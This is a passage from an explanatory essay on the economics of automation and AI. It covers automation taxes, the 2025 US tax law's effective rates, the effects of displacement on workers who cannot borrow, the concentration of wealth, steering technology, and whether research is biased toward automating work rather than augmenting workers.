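| Automation tax of 13.07%, labour tax cut to 24.89% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.18% |

An automation tax is unnecessary when other taxes are optimal, because firms then face the right prices. It helps when politics or the fear of capital moving abroad rules out the optimal rates. The last tasks that firms automate are by definition so-so automation, so leaving them to people loses almost no output (0.10 per cent in the second row), while keeping people in work is valuable as long as taxes hold employment too low.

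In the third row, the tax on capital is lower, even though the economy already favours capital, because cheaper capital also deepens automation in tasks that machines already do, which helps workers. A general tax on capital would discourage this deepening, whereas the automation tax falls only on the marginal tasks.

The welfare gains are small. Moving to the best taxes raises employment by 4 per cent but welfare by 0.38 per cent of consumption, because people who work more give up time that was worth nearly as much to them as what they gain. The automation tax alone raises welfare by 0.09 per cent. Even on these estimates, taxes are a modest source of excessive automation. The gains are larger with a higher starting tax rate on labour of 33.5 per cent, at which the optimal reform raises employment by 6.07 per cent and welfare by 0.81 per cent.

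Acemoglu and colleagues have a stronger case on how governments spend money to create jobs. They compare the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the same revenue:

| Reform, starting from the rates of 2000 | Employment | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cut from 20% to 10% (what happened) | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Capital tax cut to 8.58%, with an automation tax of 11.42% | +2.43% | $67,316 |
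| Labour tax cut from 25.5% to 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Labour tax cut to 18.22%, capital tax raised to 26.65% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

### The 2025 tax law

Bonus depreciation had fallen to 40 per cent for 2025 and would have ended in 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 reconciliation act, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment and software. It also extended the deduction to factory buildings and loosened the limit on deducting interest. Firms can again deduct research costs immediately, after several years of having to spread them over five.

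| Corporate investment | Effective rate before the act | Effective rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Software bought ready-made | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Software made to order | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

The tax rate still depends heavily on how a firm finances its investment. For equipment, the new rate is 9.3 per cent when the firm uses shareholders' money and −21.2 per cent when it borrows.

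These figures come from a different model, so they are not a direct continuation of the 2020 series, but they are close to its 5 per cent. *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) still gives the 2020 estimates of 25.5 per cent for labour and 5 per cent for software and equipment. The act also made the 2017 income tax cuts permanent, but this did little to narrow the gap because the cuts already applied in 2025.

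The tax system favours machines less than the gap between the rates suggests, because the tax on a robot falls only on its return, and most of a robot's yearly cost is wear. Raising the rate on the bakery's robot from 5 per cent to 25.5 would raise its yearly cost by about 7 per cent, whereas a 25.5 per cent tax on labour makes a worker cost 34 per cent more than the worker gets. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 act cut the yearly cost of corporate equipment by 2.5 per cent and will raise business investment by about 1.3 per cent.

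The 2020 model also has this weakness. It assumes that capital wears out at 5.5 per cent a year, a reasonable average when buildings are included. But the same paper reports rates of 13.9 per cent for equipment and 23.4 per cent for software, the kinds of capital that replace workers. The model therefore probably overstates how much capital taxes affect the choice between a worker and a machine.

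### Is the tax system really biased?

Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the tax bias toward machines does not exist. Firms deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct machines the same way is equal treatment. The only remaining difference is the employer's payroll tax, and economists generally think that workers bear it through lower pay, in which case it does not make them more expensive to hire.

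The point about wages is right. In the bakery's case, expensing brings the cost of the robot to 20,000 dollars, which equals its cost to society. But the argument leaves out interest. A firm that expenses a machine and also deducts the interest on the loan used to buy it does get a subsidy.

Michel also thinks the 5 per cent figure is largely an artefact of timing, since expensing only lets firms take the same deductions earlier. The economist Eric Zwick had a similar worry in a published comment on the 2020 paper, because tax receipts dip when firms take deductions early and recover later. That would be a serious problem if the low rate appeared only in data on receipts, but the Congressional Research Service gets 3.3 per cent using the official tax rate and counting taxes over the whole life of an investment.

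Whether a payroll tax causes excess automation depends on how workers respond to lower pay. If they work just as much, the tax reduces their income but not employment, so it doesn't lead firms to automate too much. If some of them leave, employers have to pay more to keep the rest, and the packer example applies. Wages already at the legal minimum can't fall to absorb the tax.

Acemoglu and colleagues count the whole payroll tax as a loss to the worker, which seems too much, because payroll taxes pay for pensions and people who have paid more often receive more. If workers got back half the value of their payroll taxes through pensions, the effective tax rate on labour would fall from 25.5 per cent to roughly 18, about the optimal rate in the model. The tax on capital would still be far below its optimal rate. However, the baseline estimate for labour also leaves out the 8 percentage points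 that would be added by counting the benefits people lose when they work.

Hemel (2019), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, asks whether a robot is capital at all or the stored-up labour of the people who made it. Suppose the whole price of the bakery's robot is the pay of engineers who, like the packer, get 75 cents of each dollar their employer spends on them. The robot then cost 75,000 dollars' worth of people's time, and a year's use costs society 15,000 dollars instead of 20,000. That is less than the packer's 18,000, so replacing the packer is no longer wasteful. The issue does not arise in the main version of the 2020 model, because households there make machines out of goods they already own. Real robots also take metal, energy and other machines to make, so the yearly cost to society would lie somewhere between 15,000 and 20,000 dollars.

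### How much savings respond to taxes

When Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo presented the paper, their choice of 0.65 for the capital elasticity drew the most criticism. If people save much less when the government taxes their returns, a high tax on capital shrinks the stock of machines and buildings and makes workers less productive. Economists have often assumed that the elasticity is infinite in the long run, in which case the best tax on capital in the formula is zero.

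The evidence for a low elasticity of capital supply comes mostly from wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. The estimates range from 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years, and long-run projections for the Danish wealthy range from 0.58 to 1.15. Zwick pointed to estimates between 6 and 14 from an early round of bonus depreciation. Lawrence Katz, another commentator, thought the American elasticity could exceed 1 because capital can move between countries.

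Under the formulas, with the other numbers unchanged, the system favours capital too much at the 10 per cent capital tax of the 2010s unless the elasticity is above about 2.8. At a 5 per cent tax, the threshold is about 5.9. The wealth-tax estimates are well below both thresholds, while Zwick's are above both. If labour supply is at the low end of the estimates (0.46) and wages contain no rents, the threshold at a 10 per cent tax falls to about 1.4, and the elasticity could be that high if Katz's doubts are justified.

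Acemoglu replied that firms may be able to get capital easily even though households as a whole don't save much more when returns rise. The optimal tax depends on the response of total household saving, which the wealth-tax studies come closer to measuring. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size, which also depends on assuming that borrowing and lending work well. If capital markets have a gap of 15 per cent like the labour market's, the gains from reform fall by about half. Katz added that the decline of unions may have shrunk worker rents since the 1980s, which would offset some of the effect of lower capital taxes.

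### What happened to jobs when machines got cheaper

Economists can use bonus depreciation to test how cheaper capital affects workers, because some firms gain much more from it than others. It affects what firms buy. The Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment* cites research by Zwick and Mahon on more than 120,000 firms. Investment in qualifying equipment rose by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010, relative to investment in assets that did not qualify.

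Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census records to compare how American factories changed when tax policy made capital cheaper for some than for others. Factories with cheaper capital invested more, produced more and employed more people, which suggests that firms did not use the tax savings mainly to replace workers. Demand rose most for production workers, the people who work directly with the machines. Wages and productivity did not rise.

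Curtis and colleagues explain this with a model in which cheaper capital lowers a plant's production costs, so the plant grows and needs more of every input. Production workers and machines are also complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a comparison of counties with a similar result. Counties at the 75th percentile of exposure to bonus depreciation had 2 per cent more employment and 3.3 per cent more investment than those at the 25th, with no change in wages.

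These studies rule out the claim that tax breaks for machines destroy jobs, at least in manufacturing. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the tax system causes excessive automation, because cutting the capital tax also raises employment in the 2020 model, by 1 per cent. The argument is that spending the same money on cutting labour taxes would have created over three times as many jobs. Comparing plants that got larger and smaller tax breaks cannot test that.

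The finding that machines and production workers are complements is harder to reconcile with the model. The model includes such an effect for tasks that machines already do, but it also assumes that cheaper capital leads firms to give machines more tasks, which should hurt production workers first. Either this further automation was small, or the growth of the plants outweighed it. The lack of any productivity gain is consistent with so-so automation, but equally consistent with plants buying more of the machines they already had.

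Other evidence on who gains is mixed. Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found that firms that bought more equipment in response to depreciation incentives hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. Part of the employment gain may also come at the expense of rivals, since a plant with cheaper machines can undercut a plant without them. Katz cites French research in which investment in automation raised employment in industries that face international competition but not in others. This would be expected if firms in the exposed industries take sales from foreign producers, while firms in the other industries take them from other French firms.

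## Displaced workers who cannot borrow, and gains that are not shared

Firms can automate too fast even when wages contain no rents and the tax system treats workers and machines alike. A welder whose job goes to a robot may need years to settle into another occupation, and needs money to live on in the meantime. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that slow job changes and limits on borrowing together are enough to make the market outcome inefficient.

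### Why the timing of a loss matters

People's earnings usually fall sharply after a layoff and later recover in part. Workers who expect to earn more in five years would like to borrow against that income now, but lenders are wary of people without a job. Beraja and Zorzi cite studies in which laid-off workers try to borrow and often cannot get enough to keep up their spending.

This argument for excessive automation holds only if workers are slow to change occupation and cannot borrow freely. If welders could change occupation overnight, any loss of pay would be permanent, and borrowing would not help them. The timing of the loss would not matter if they could borrow freely.

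Suppose there are two periods of equal length, now and later, and the market interest rate is zero. Firms have bought robots up to the point where the last one just breaks even.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Welder's income | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Nurse's income | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Effect of the last robot on total output | −$100 | +$100 |
| Effect on the welder | −$200 | +$100 |
| Effect on the nurse | +$100 | $0 |

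Robots lower the welder's pay at first. Later, after moving to work that robots make more valuable, the welder gains a little. The nurse gains at first because robots raise demand for work that robots cannot do. That gain disappears later, when former welders compete for the same jobs.

The firm spends 100 dollars now to get 100 dollars later, so at an interest rate of zero it neither gains nor loses. But the timing matters a good deal to the welder. If a 1 per cent rise in spending is worth the same to everyone, a dollar is worth twice as much to the welder now as it will be later.

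Suppose the government stops the firm from buying that last robot, and also discourages some welders from moving into nursing, which shifts 100 dollars of later income from the welder to the nurse. The nurse loses 100 dollars now and gains 100 later, and is no worse off. The welder gains 200 dollars now and loses 200 later, and is better off because the two policies together work like a loan that no bank would make.

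### Efficiency without any weight on equality

The market outcome in the example is constrained inefficient because the government improved on it without being able to lend money or send cash to displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi prove that such an improvement is possible in almost any economy of this kind once displaced workers reach their borrowing limit.

Helping the welder without hurting the nurse takes both policies. With the automation tax alone, the nurse loses 100 dollars, but the tax can still be worthwhile to a government that does not care about equality. Beraja and Zorzi leave equality out by, in effect, valuing a steady dollar, meaning one received in every period, the same whoever gets it. Without the robot, the welder gains 200 dollars now and loses 100 later, which the welder values as much as a steady 100 dollars. The nurse's loss is equivalent to losing a steady 50 dollars,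 so together they gain a steady 50 dollars.

If the welder could borrow at the market rate, the same change would be worth a steady 50 to the welder. That would cancel the nurse's loss, and the robot would only have moved money from one person to another.

The argument applies only while workers are moving between jobs. Once the welders have changed jobs and their incomes have recovered, the government has no reason to keep taxing robots. The argument therefore supports slower automation, but not fewer robots in the long run.

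### How much slower, and for how much gain

To measure these effects, Beraja and Zorzi build a fuller model of the American economy, starting in 1980, when 56 per cent of workers had routine jobs. In the model, a tenth of workers change occupation each year, and they lose 18 per cent of their productivity the first time they do. Nobody can borrow, and unemployment benefits replace 40 per cent of lost pay. Beraja and Zorzi set the falling cost of automation so that the pay gap between routine and other occupations widens as fast as it did in the data. They check the model against the share of workers in routine jobs in 2020, which is 39 per cent in the model and about 41 per cent in reality.

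Without intervention, firms get halfway to their final level of automation in 16 years, compared with 22 years at the optimum. The tax that achieves the optimum starts at about 5 per cent of investment in automation, rises to about 7 per cent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
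| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The June 2022 version of *Inefficient Automation* put the overall gain at 4 per cent, twenty times the published figure, and at about 6 per cent for a government that values equality. The published figure stays between 0.19 and 0.29 per cent when Beraja and Zorzi change their assumptions about savings, job mobility and how fast machines wear out.

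The tax brings the economy a modest gain of a fifth of a per cent, but it matters more to the automated workers it is meant to help. They end up 0.60 per cent worse off than other workers with the tax, compared with 1.58 per cent without it.

It is hard to say what this implies for artificial intelligence. The gains are larger in simulations where the pay gap opens faster than it did after 1980, so quick displacement would strengthen the case. But Beraja and Zorzi point out that language-based AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than welders can.

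### Would insurance or credit do better?

Lending money to displaced workers who cannot borrow, or insuring them, seems simpler than taxing automation. Well-targeted transfers would remove the need for the tax, but Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can target them, because officials would need to know who lost income to automation and when. Paying everyone avoids that problem, but the government must later raise taxes to cover the payments, which may push other workers to their borrowing limits.

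The 2022 version of *Inefficient Automation* tested a generous form of social insurance, a payment of 10,000 dollars to each worker displaced by automation. The payment raised welfare by less than slowing automation did, because it did little for workers in the middle years of a long transition. Even with the payment in place, slowing automation brought sizeable gains. But these results come from the same model as the 4 per cent figure, so they carry less weight than they once did.

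The published version includes unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes from the start. It calculates that a wage supplement would have to total 19,116 dollars per automated worker over the whole transition, or about 1.1 trillion dollars for all of them, to help those workers as much as the tax does. The American scheme for workers who lose their jobs to trade would cost 27.6 billion dollars on the same basis.

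This comparison makes the supplements sound worse than they are. A transfer moves money without using it up, and the 1.1 trillion dollars, spread over decades, is about a sixth of one year's wages in the model. The real cost is the economic activity that the extra taxes discourage. The comparison shows that governments spend very little on displaced workers, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't spend more.

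To tax automation, officials also need enough information to tell machines that displace workers from machines that don't. Beraja and Zorzi think this is feasible for some equipment. Nevada, for example, taxes transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and South Korea has cut its tax credit for automation. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that it could be harder for AI software. Their result doesn't require a net tax on machines, since a government that subsidises them could reduce the subsidy for a while.

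Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also find that temporary taxes on new technology raise welfare, after allowing for existing income taxes and assistance programmes and for the chance that protected workers try less hard to move to other work. They apply the same formulas to Chinese imports and to Colombia's 1990 trade opening, which they think should have been more gradual. If the argument for temporary taxes holds for robots, it probably holds for imports as well.

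### The compensation test

The argument so far gives no weight to equality, but many people who worry about automation care about it. They would object to a change that made the rich richer and workers poorer even if it was efficient.

Economists often judge such changes by the compensation test, which Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. When robots took over 10 of the 100 hours of cable installation, the installers lost 200 dollars and everyone else gained about 220 in total, so the change passes.

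The usual complaint about the test is that it does not require the winners to pay the losers. It also ignores the cost of transferring the money. If a tenth is lost to administration or because taxed people work less, the winners' 220 dollars become 198, which is not enough to compensate the losers.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises those of workers it complements. In the model, taxing the second group can leave everyone better off. This result relies on the assumption that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so the tax does not reduce total income.

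### How the gains reach the owners of wealth

In the simplest version of the task model, workers eventually gain from automation without any transfers, because investment brings the return on capital back to its old level.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that the return doesn't fall all the way back. Fortunes get lost or spent, for instance when heirs run through them, so the economy holds more capital only if wealth pays a permanently higher return. In the basic version of their model the return is

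*r* = ρ + *p* × σ × α

where ρ is the return that would just persuade people to hold their wealth steady, *p* is the chance of losing a fortune in a given year, σ measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time, and α is capital's share of income after wear. With *p* at 4.5 per cent and σ at 2, a rise in α from 20 to 30 per cent adds 0.9 percentage points to the return for good. People who already own wealth then build it up faster, and less of the gain is left for wages.

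Moll and colleagues ask what would have happened to Americans if automation of routine jobs explained the whole fall in the labour share between 1980 and 2014. They compare the economy before with the one it would eventually settle into:

| Position in the income distribution | Change in total income |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | −5% to −10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | about 0 |
| Just inside the top 1% | +20% |
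| Top 0.1% | +55% |

In the paper's model, automation raises productivity by about 2 per cent, but about half of households end up poorer. In a standard model where the return does fall back, every group gains between 10 and 18 per cent.

The data partly fit this. Interest rates on safe assets have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on the portfolios of the richest 1 per cent has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Capital income accounts for between 30 and 70 per cent of income growth at the very top, depending on the data and on how one classifies the profits of owner-run businesses.

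The weak point in Moll and colleagues' model is its assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share. They acknowledge that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would concentrate wealth at the top in the same way. Top incomes also change much more slowly in the model than they did in reality. The model is therefore better evidence of how automation can enrich owners than of how much it has enriched them.

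### Steering technology instead of sharing the gains

If transfers are costly, or voters won't support them, a government might try to influence which technologies people develop. In a 2021 draft of their paper on steering, Korinek and Stiglitz find that a government able to redistribute money freely should let firms choose the most productive technology and then share out the gains. When redistribution is limited, the government should judge each technology by its effect on each group's income, giving more weight to a dollar that goes to poorer people.

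One of their examples uses the same formula for output as the worked example with two units of capital and one of labour. The table applies their rule to those numbers, with one group that owns all the capital and another that does all the work. It assumes that the government cares equally about both groups and that a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to each.

| | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
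|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 67% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Steering, no transfers | 58% | 2.96 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| Market, with free transfers | 67% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Steering raises workers' income by 23 per cent and lowers output by only 1.4 per cent. The owners lose 0.27 and the workers gain 0.23, so about 16 cents of each dollar the owners give up is lost. Milder steering, which stops automation at 64 per cent of tasks, loses about 6 cents per dollar, because the last tasks that firms automate save them almost nothing. A government whose taxes also waste money should therefore combine some steering with some redistribution through taxes.

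The example holds capital fixed, which makes steering look better than it is. If investment responds to the higher return, automation eventually raises pay, so holding it back lowers workers' later pay. The size of that loss depends on how far the return falls back, and here Moll and colleagues depart from the standard model. Atolia (2025) reports a simulation of American automation in which workers do best if the government lowers both capital taxes and transfers during the transition. Workers then gain only 0.7 per cent, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6 per cent.

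### What steering would require

Steering also takes knowledge that governments may not have. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article by Korinek for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends AI assistants that make workers more productive over autonomous vehicles that replace them. But a tool that helps workers can still lower their pay, as with the better drill. In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this happened to drivers when ride-hailing apps cut the time spent looking for passengers. An official would have to know, before the technology exists, how demand will respond to it.

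Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge the practical difficulties and offer their formulas as a guide to direction. They suggest relying on people who know more than a ministry does, such as inventors and works councils. Governments already choose which research to fund and could consider how that research will affect jobs. They could also tax labour less, which doesn't require judging particular inventions.

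Another objection is that slowing or redirecting automation delays cheaper goods for everybody. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026), an opinion piece from the free-market Manhattan Institute, warns that such policies may slow the gains they are meant to share. Beraja and Zorzi account for this delay, which is why other workers and later generations lose in their results, but they leave out people abroad. Poorer countries would wait longer for cheap goods and machines, though those that depend on low-wage exports might benefit from the delay. A government that slows automation to help its own workers has little reason to find out which effect is larger.

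The political argument for steering is weaker than the economic one. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2017 that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers with taxes that don't distort anyone's choices. If so, the only obstacle to compensation is political, and the interests that block transfers may block robot taxes as well. They reply that people want jobs for more than the money, and that large permanent transfers to people without work would be hard to sustain. That is plausible, but Korinek and Stiglitz offer no evidence that voters or lobbies would accept steering more easily than transfers.

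In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to reduce the value of labour, but less valuable past a certain point, when redistribution becomes the better policy. In his INET article, Korinek describes steering as a way to gain time to build the institutions for that stage, and suggests a universal income that starts small and grows with income from sources other than work.

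## Why research may favour automation

Even a government that could share out the gains from technology perfectly might want to influence invention, because inventors may be working on the wrong things. Their reward depends on how much more buyers will pay than the product costs to make, which can be a poor measure of an invention's value to society. In the 2010s Americans spent about 10 billion dollars a year on antibiotics and more than 30 billion on dietary supplements, although Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* that no well-established study shows the supplements work. The paper uses the model with two technologies to study how far the market's mix of inventions is from the best one.

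### Markups and side effects

The two fields here are automation and technology that makes workers more productive. Scientists follow profit, which misleads them in two ways.

Markups can differ between the fields. Suppose one machine costs 100 dollars to make and sells for 125, so a fifth of the price is profit. Another costs 100 and sells for 150, so a third is profit. If buyers spend the same amount on both, an inventor earns about 1.7 times as much from the second. But the extra output an invention brings depends on how much people spend on the products it helps to make, not on how much of that spending is profit. Too many scientists therefore work in the field with the higher markup. A high markup also discourages buyers from using a machine, which is a reason for society to want more of what the machine makes, but Acemoglu shows that this effect is weaker.

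Inventors also ignore side effects. When a machine displaces a worker who earned a rent, the worker loses that rent, but the loss does not reduce the inventor's profit.

Acemoglu compares the market with a planner who can tell scientists which field to work in but cannot change prices, wages or markups. Call the number of machine types in the second field for each type in the first the mix. Then

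best mix / market mix = [(*m*₁/*m*₂) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

where *m* is the share of each dollar of sales that is profit, and τ is the harm from side effects as a fraction of what the field adds to output. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution and δ measures path dependence.

If both fields have the same markup and no side effects, the bracket equals 1 and the market produces the right mix of research. The elasticity and path dependence appear only in the exponent, so they can magnify a distortion but cannot create one. If automation pays inventors slightly too much, scientists switch to it until their inventions have made automated goods cheap enough to remove the extra profit. When σ is high, buyers take more of these goods with only a small fall in price, so more scientists switch before the extra profit disappears. Path dependence increases the shift further, and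 as δσ approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit.

### The estimate for automation

Acemoglu gets an elasticity of 1.69 and a δσ of 0.40 from the data on ageing and patents, so the exponent is 1.69/(1 − 0.40), or about 2.8. He assumes equal markups in the two fields and rents worth 15 per cent of pay, and he converts the rents into a side effect of 7 per cent. The socially best ratio of automation patents to others is then 0.93^2.8, or 82 per cent, of the market's ratio. In 2005 the world had about 15 automation patents for every 100 others, so the best number would have been about 12. Without path dependence, the exponent would be 1.69 and the best ratio would be 12 per cent below the market's instead of 18.

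The table sets this beside his estimates for medicine and car engines. Welfare is the wellbeing of a typical household, counting the side effects.

| Fields compared | What distorts research | Exponent | Best mix as a share of the market's | Welfare gain, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation against other technology | Rents of 15% | 2.8 | 82% | 1% |
| Automation against other technology | Rents of 7.5% | 2.8 | 91% | 0.2% |
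| Curing against preventing disease | Profit of 63 cents per dollar of sales against 32 | 1.2 | 43% | 6% (of health care only) |
| Fossil-fuel against clean car engines | Climate damage to the United States, 13% | 5.8 | 44% | 3% |

In car engines, a side effect of 13 per cent shifts the best mix about as much as a twofold gap in profit margins does in medicine, because the exponent is much larger for car engines.

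There is little evidence that markups steer research. Acemoglu knows of one relevant study, in which Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that the fixed length of American patents gives firms more reason to develop treatments for late-stage cancer than treatments for early-stage cancer or ways to prevent the disease.

The welfare gain from changing the mix of research between automation and other technology is small because, with equal markups, the market's mix already produces the most output. A small change in the mix reduces output very little, so the whole benefit comes from reducing automation's side effect. The best mix has about 14 per cent less automation technology than the market's and about 5 per cent more of the other technology. Since the side effect is 7 per cent, having 14 per cent less automation technology is worth about 1 per cent of consumption. If rents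 are half as large, the side effect and the shift in research both halve, and the gain falls to about a quarter of its size.

The 18 per cent estimate is much less certain than the calculation suggests. Small changes in σ and δ change the exponent a lot, so other versions of the regression give gaps from about 20 to 66 per cent, and data on machinery firms give 39 and 53 per cent.

There is a bigger problem in the step from rents to the side effect. Acemoglu multiplies the 15 per cent rent by the fall in employment that goes with a proportional rise in automation, taken from a study of industrial robots:

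0.15 × 0.39 × 0.73/0.63 = 0.07

Here 0.39 is the fall in the employed share of the population for each extra robot per thousand workers, 0.73 is the number of robots per thousand workers, and 0.63 is the employed share. But the robot study's 0.39 is in percentage points, which is 0.0039 as a fraction. If 0.39 were a fraction, one more robot per thousand workers would put 62 per cent of employed people out of work. With 0.0039, the side effect is 0.07 per cent, and the best mix has only about 0.2 per cent less automation than the market mix.

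That figure is probably too low, because robots are a small part of automation and doubling all automation would displace far more people than doubling the number of robots. The wage evidence is also uncertain, but it suggests a much larger side effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that lost rents cancelled most of the productivity gains from American automation. Worker rents could therefore justify anything from almost no change in research to a very large one. The model shows convincingly that small distortions in profit can shift research a long way, but the size of the distortion in automation is unknown.

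### Machines that imitate people

The patents in these estimates date from before 2016, so the estimates provide little evidence about current artificial intelligence. For AI, the argument is mostly about what developers are trying to build.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person well enough to fool a questioner. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that matching people has been the goal of AI research ever since, openly or not, and that this goal pushes AI towards replacing them.

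Building machines that imitate human abilities is convenient for researchers. A professor has to find projects for graduate students that are new, useful and possible. If people can already do something, it is certainly possible and probably useful, so building a machine to do it is a safe project. Brynjolfsson thinks such projects are often less valuable than building machines that do what people can't. He also thinks they are often harder, because evolution had millions of years to make people good at comforting a baby or picking a ripe blueberry, while machines can easily do things no person can, such as scanning billions of web pages.

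Managers also find automation convenient. Wages are the largest cost in many companies, and a manager can put a machine into one known task, compare the results with and without it, and leave the rest of the business alone. Inventing a new product, by contrast, means finding customers and reorganising the work.

To show what imitating human work leaves out, Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and treated illness with bloodletting. Most of the value created since then has come from goods that did not exist at the time.

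The trap affects workers' power as well as their income. Knowledge that exists only in workers' heads gives them a say, because nobody can take it from them. Once a company has put that knowledge into software, the company owns it. Workers who are no longer needed have less bargaining power and political influence, so they find it harder to change the direction of technology later.

Some of the bias toward automation is not a market failure. As Salter's objection implies, a dollar saved on wages is worth no more to a firm than a dollar earned another way, so managers who overlook better uses of AI lose money, and their rivals can profit from the mistake. The market is less able to correct researchers' habits, because researchers also work for prestige. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested in 2019 that AI for teaching was less "cool" than facial recognition.

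Brynjolfsson makes a better argument, based on training. For each dollar spent on machine learning, companies may need to spend nine on training and other investments in people. Trained workers can take their skills to a competitor, so the firm pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. It doesn't face this risk with a machine that replaces the worker. Firms therefore have too little incentive to buy technology that needs skilled users, which gives inventors too little incentive to develop it.

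### What AI developers sell

Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) describe three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of 79,000 dollars a year in the United States. The first would talk anybody with a screwdriver through a repair. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third would teach them to maintain spacecraft, a trade with almost no workers yet. An airline has an obvious reason to buy the first, because it could replace skilled mechanics with lower-paid workers. If it bought the third, it would be training its staff for another industry. Tools that create new tasks are hard to sell partly because no employer yet has a budget for the work they create.

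Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why sellers may also prefer automation. The leading AI companies know how to build and market automation software for large businesses, and tools that make workers more valuable could take sales from it. Such tools may need years of investment, while automation is ready to sell. Start-ups tend to follow the same path because they build on the large companies' platforms and often hope to be bought by one of them. Buyers may also have their own reasons to want automation, such as depending less on a union.

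Beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also steer research towards automation. Many AI developers regard AGI as the field's highest goal, and a company that expects it within a few years has little reason to build a tool for workers that would take longer to pay off. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AGI is distant and that AI will be better at helping experts than at replacing them, because mistakes are more tolerable when AI assists an expert than when it works unsupervised. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

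Acemoglu and Restrepo add that some useful tools need other changes that nobody is making. AI could work out how each pupil learns best, but schools would need more teachers with more flexible skills, and without those teachers the software has few buyers.

There is little hard evidence that research is biased towards automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in 2019 that they had no definitive proof that research was going to the wrong kind of AI. In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues still described their evidence as anecdotal, and they expected the market to correct some of the problems in time. An article about their paper from MIT's business school also describes much of today's corporate use of AI as aimed at automation. By contrast, James Bessen and colleagues reported in 2018 that many AI start-ups thought their products could enhance human abilities.

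The argument about large companies also depends on margins. A dominant developer's research tilts towards automation only if automation earns a higher margin than tools that help workers, and the estimate in *Distorted Innovation* assumes equal margins. With an exponent of 2.8, a margin 10 per cent higher on automation would put the best mix about 23 per cent below the market's, a bigger gap than rents of 15 per cent produce. A higher margin on tools for workers would tilt research the other way. Data on these margins would test the argument better than accounts of what developers believe.

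### Is automation the opposite of helping workers?

If helpful tools make workers more productive, firms should want them, as Acemoglu and colleagues concede. Two of the tools they cite support this objection, since private companies developed both. The electrical company Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers need for maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that makes phone calls for drivers with impaired hearing, whose customer reviews then caught up with those of other drivers.

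Critics also doubt that anyone can sort inventions into those that replace workers and those that help them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that automating one task often makes people better at their other tasks, and that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks machines take over. According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, the same technology can automate one worker's job and augment another's.

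For experienced taxi drivers, ride-hailing apps were a form of automation, because they made expert knowledge of a city's streets unnecessary and let other people do the job. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. They do not count the apps as pro-worker, but they admit that the new drivers gained and far outnumber the old ones.

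Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. The definition requires a technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce.

The same technology can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work to the app that Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They suspect the two are technically similar, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use the assistant to monitor and dismiss workers too.

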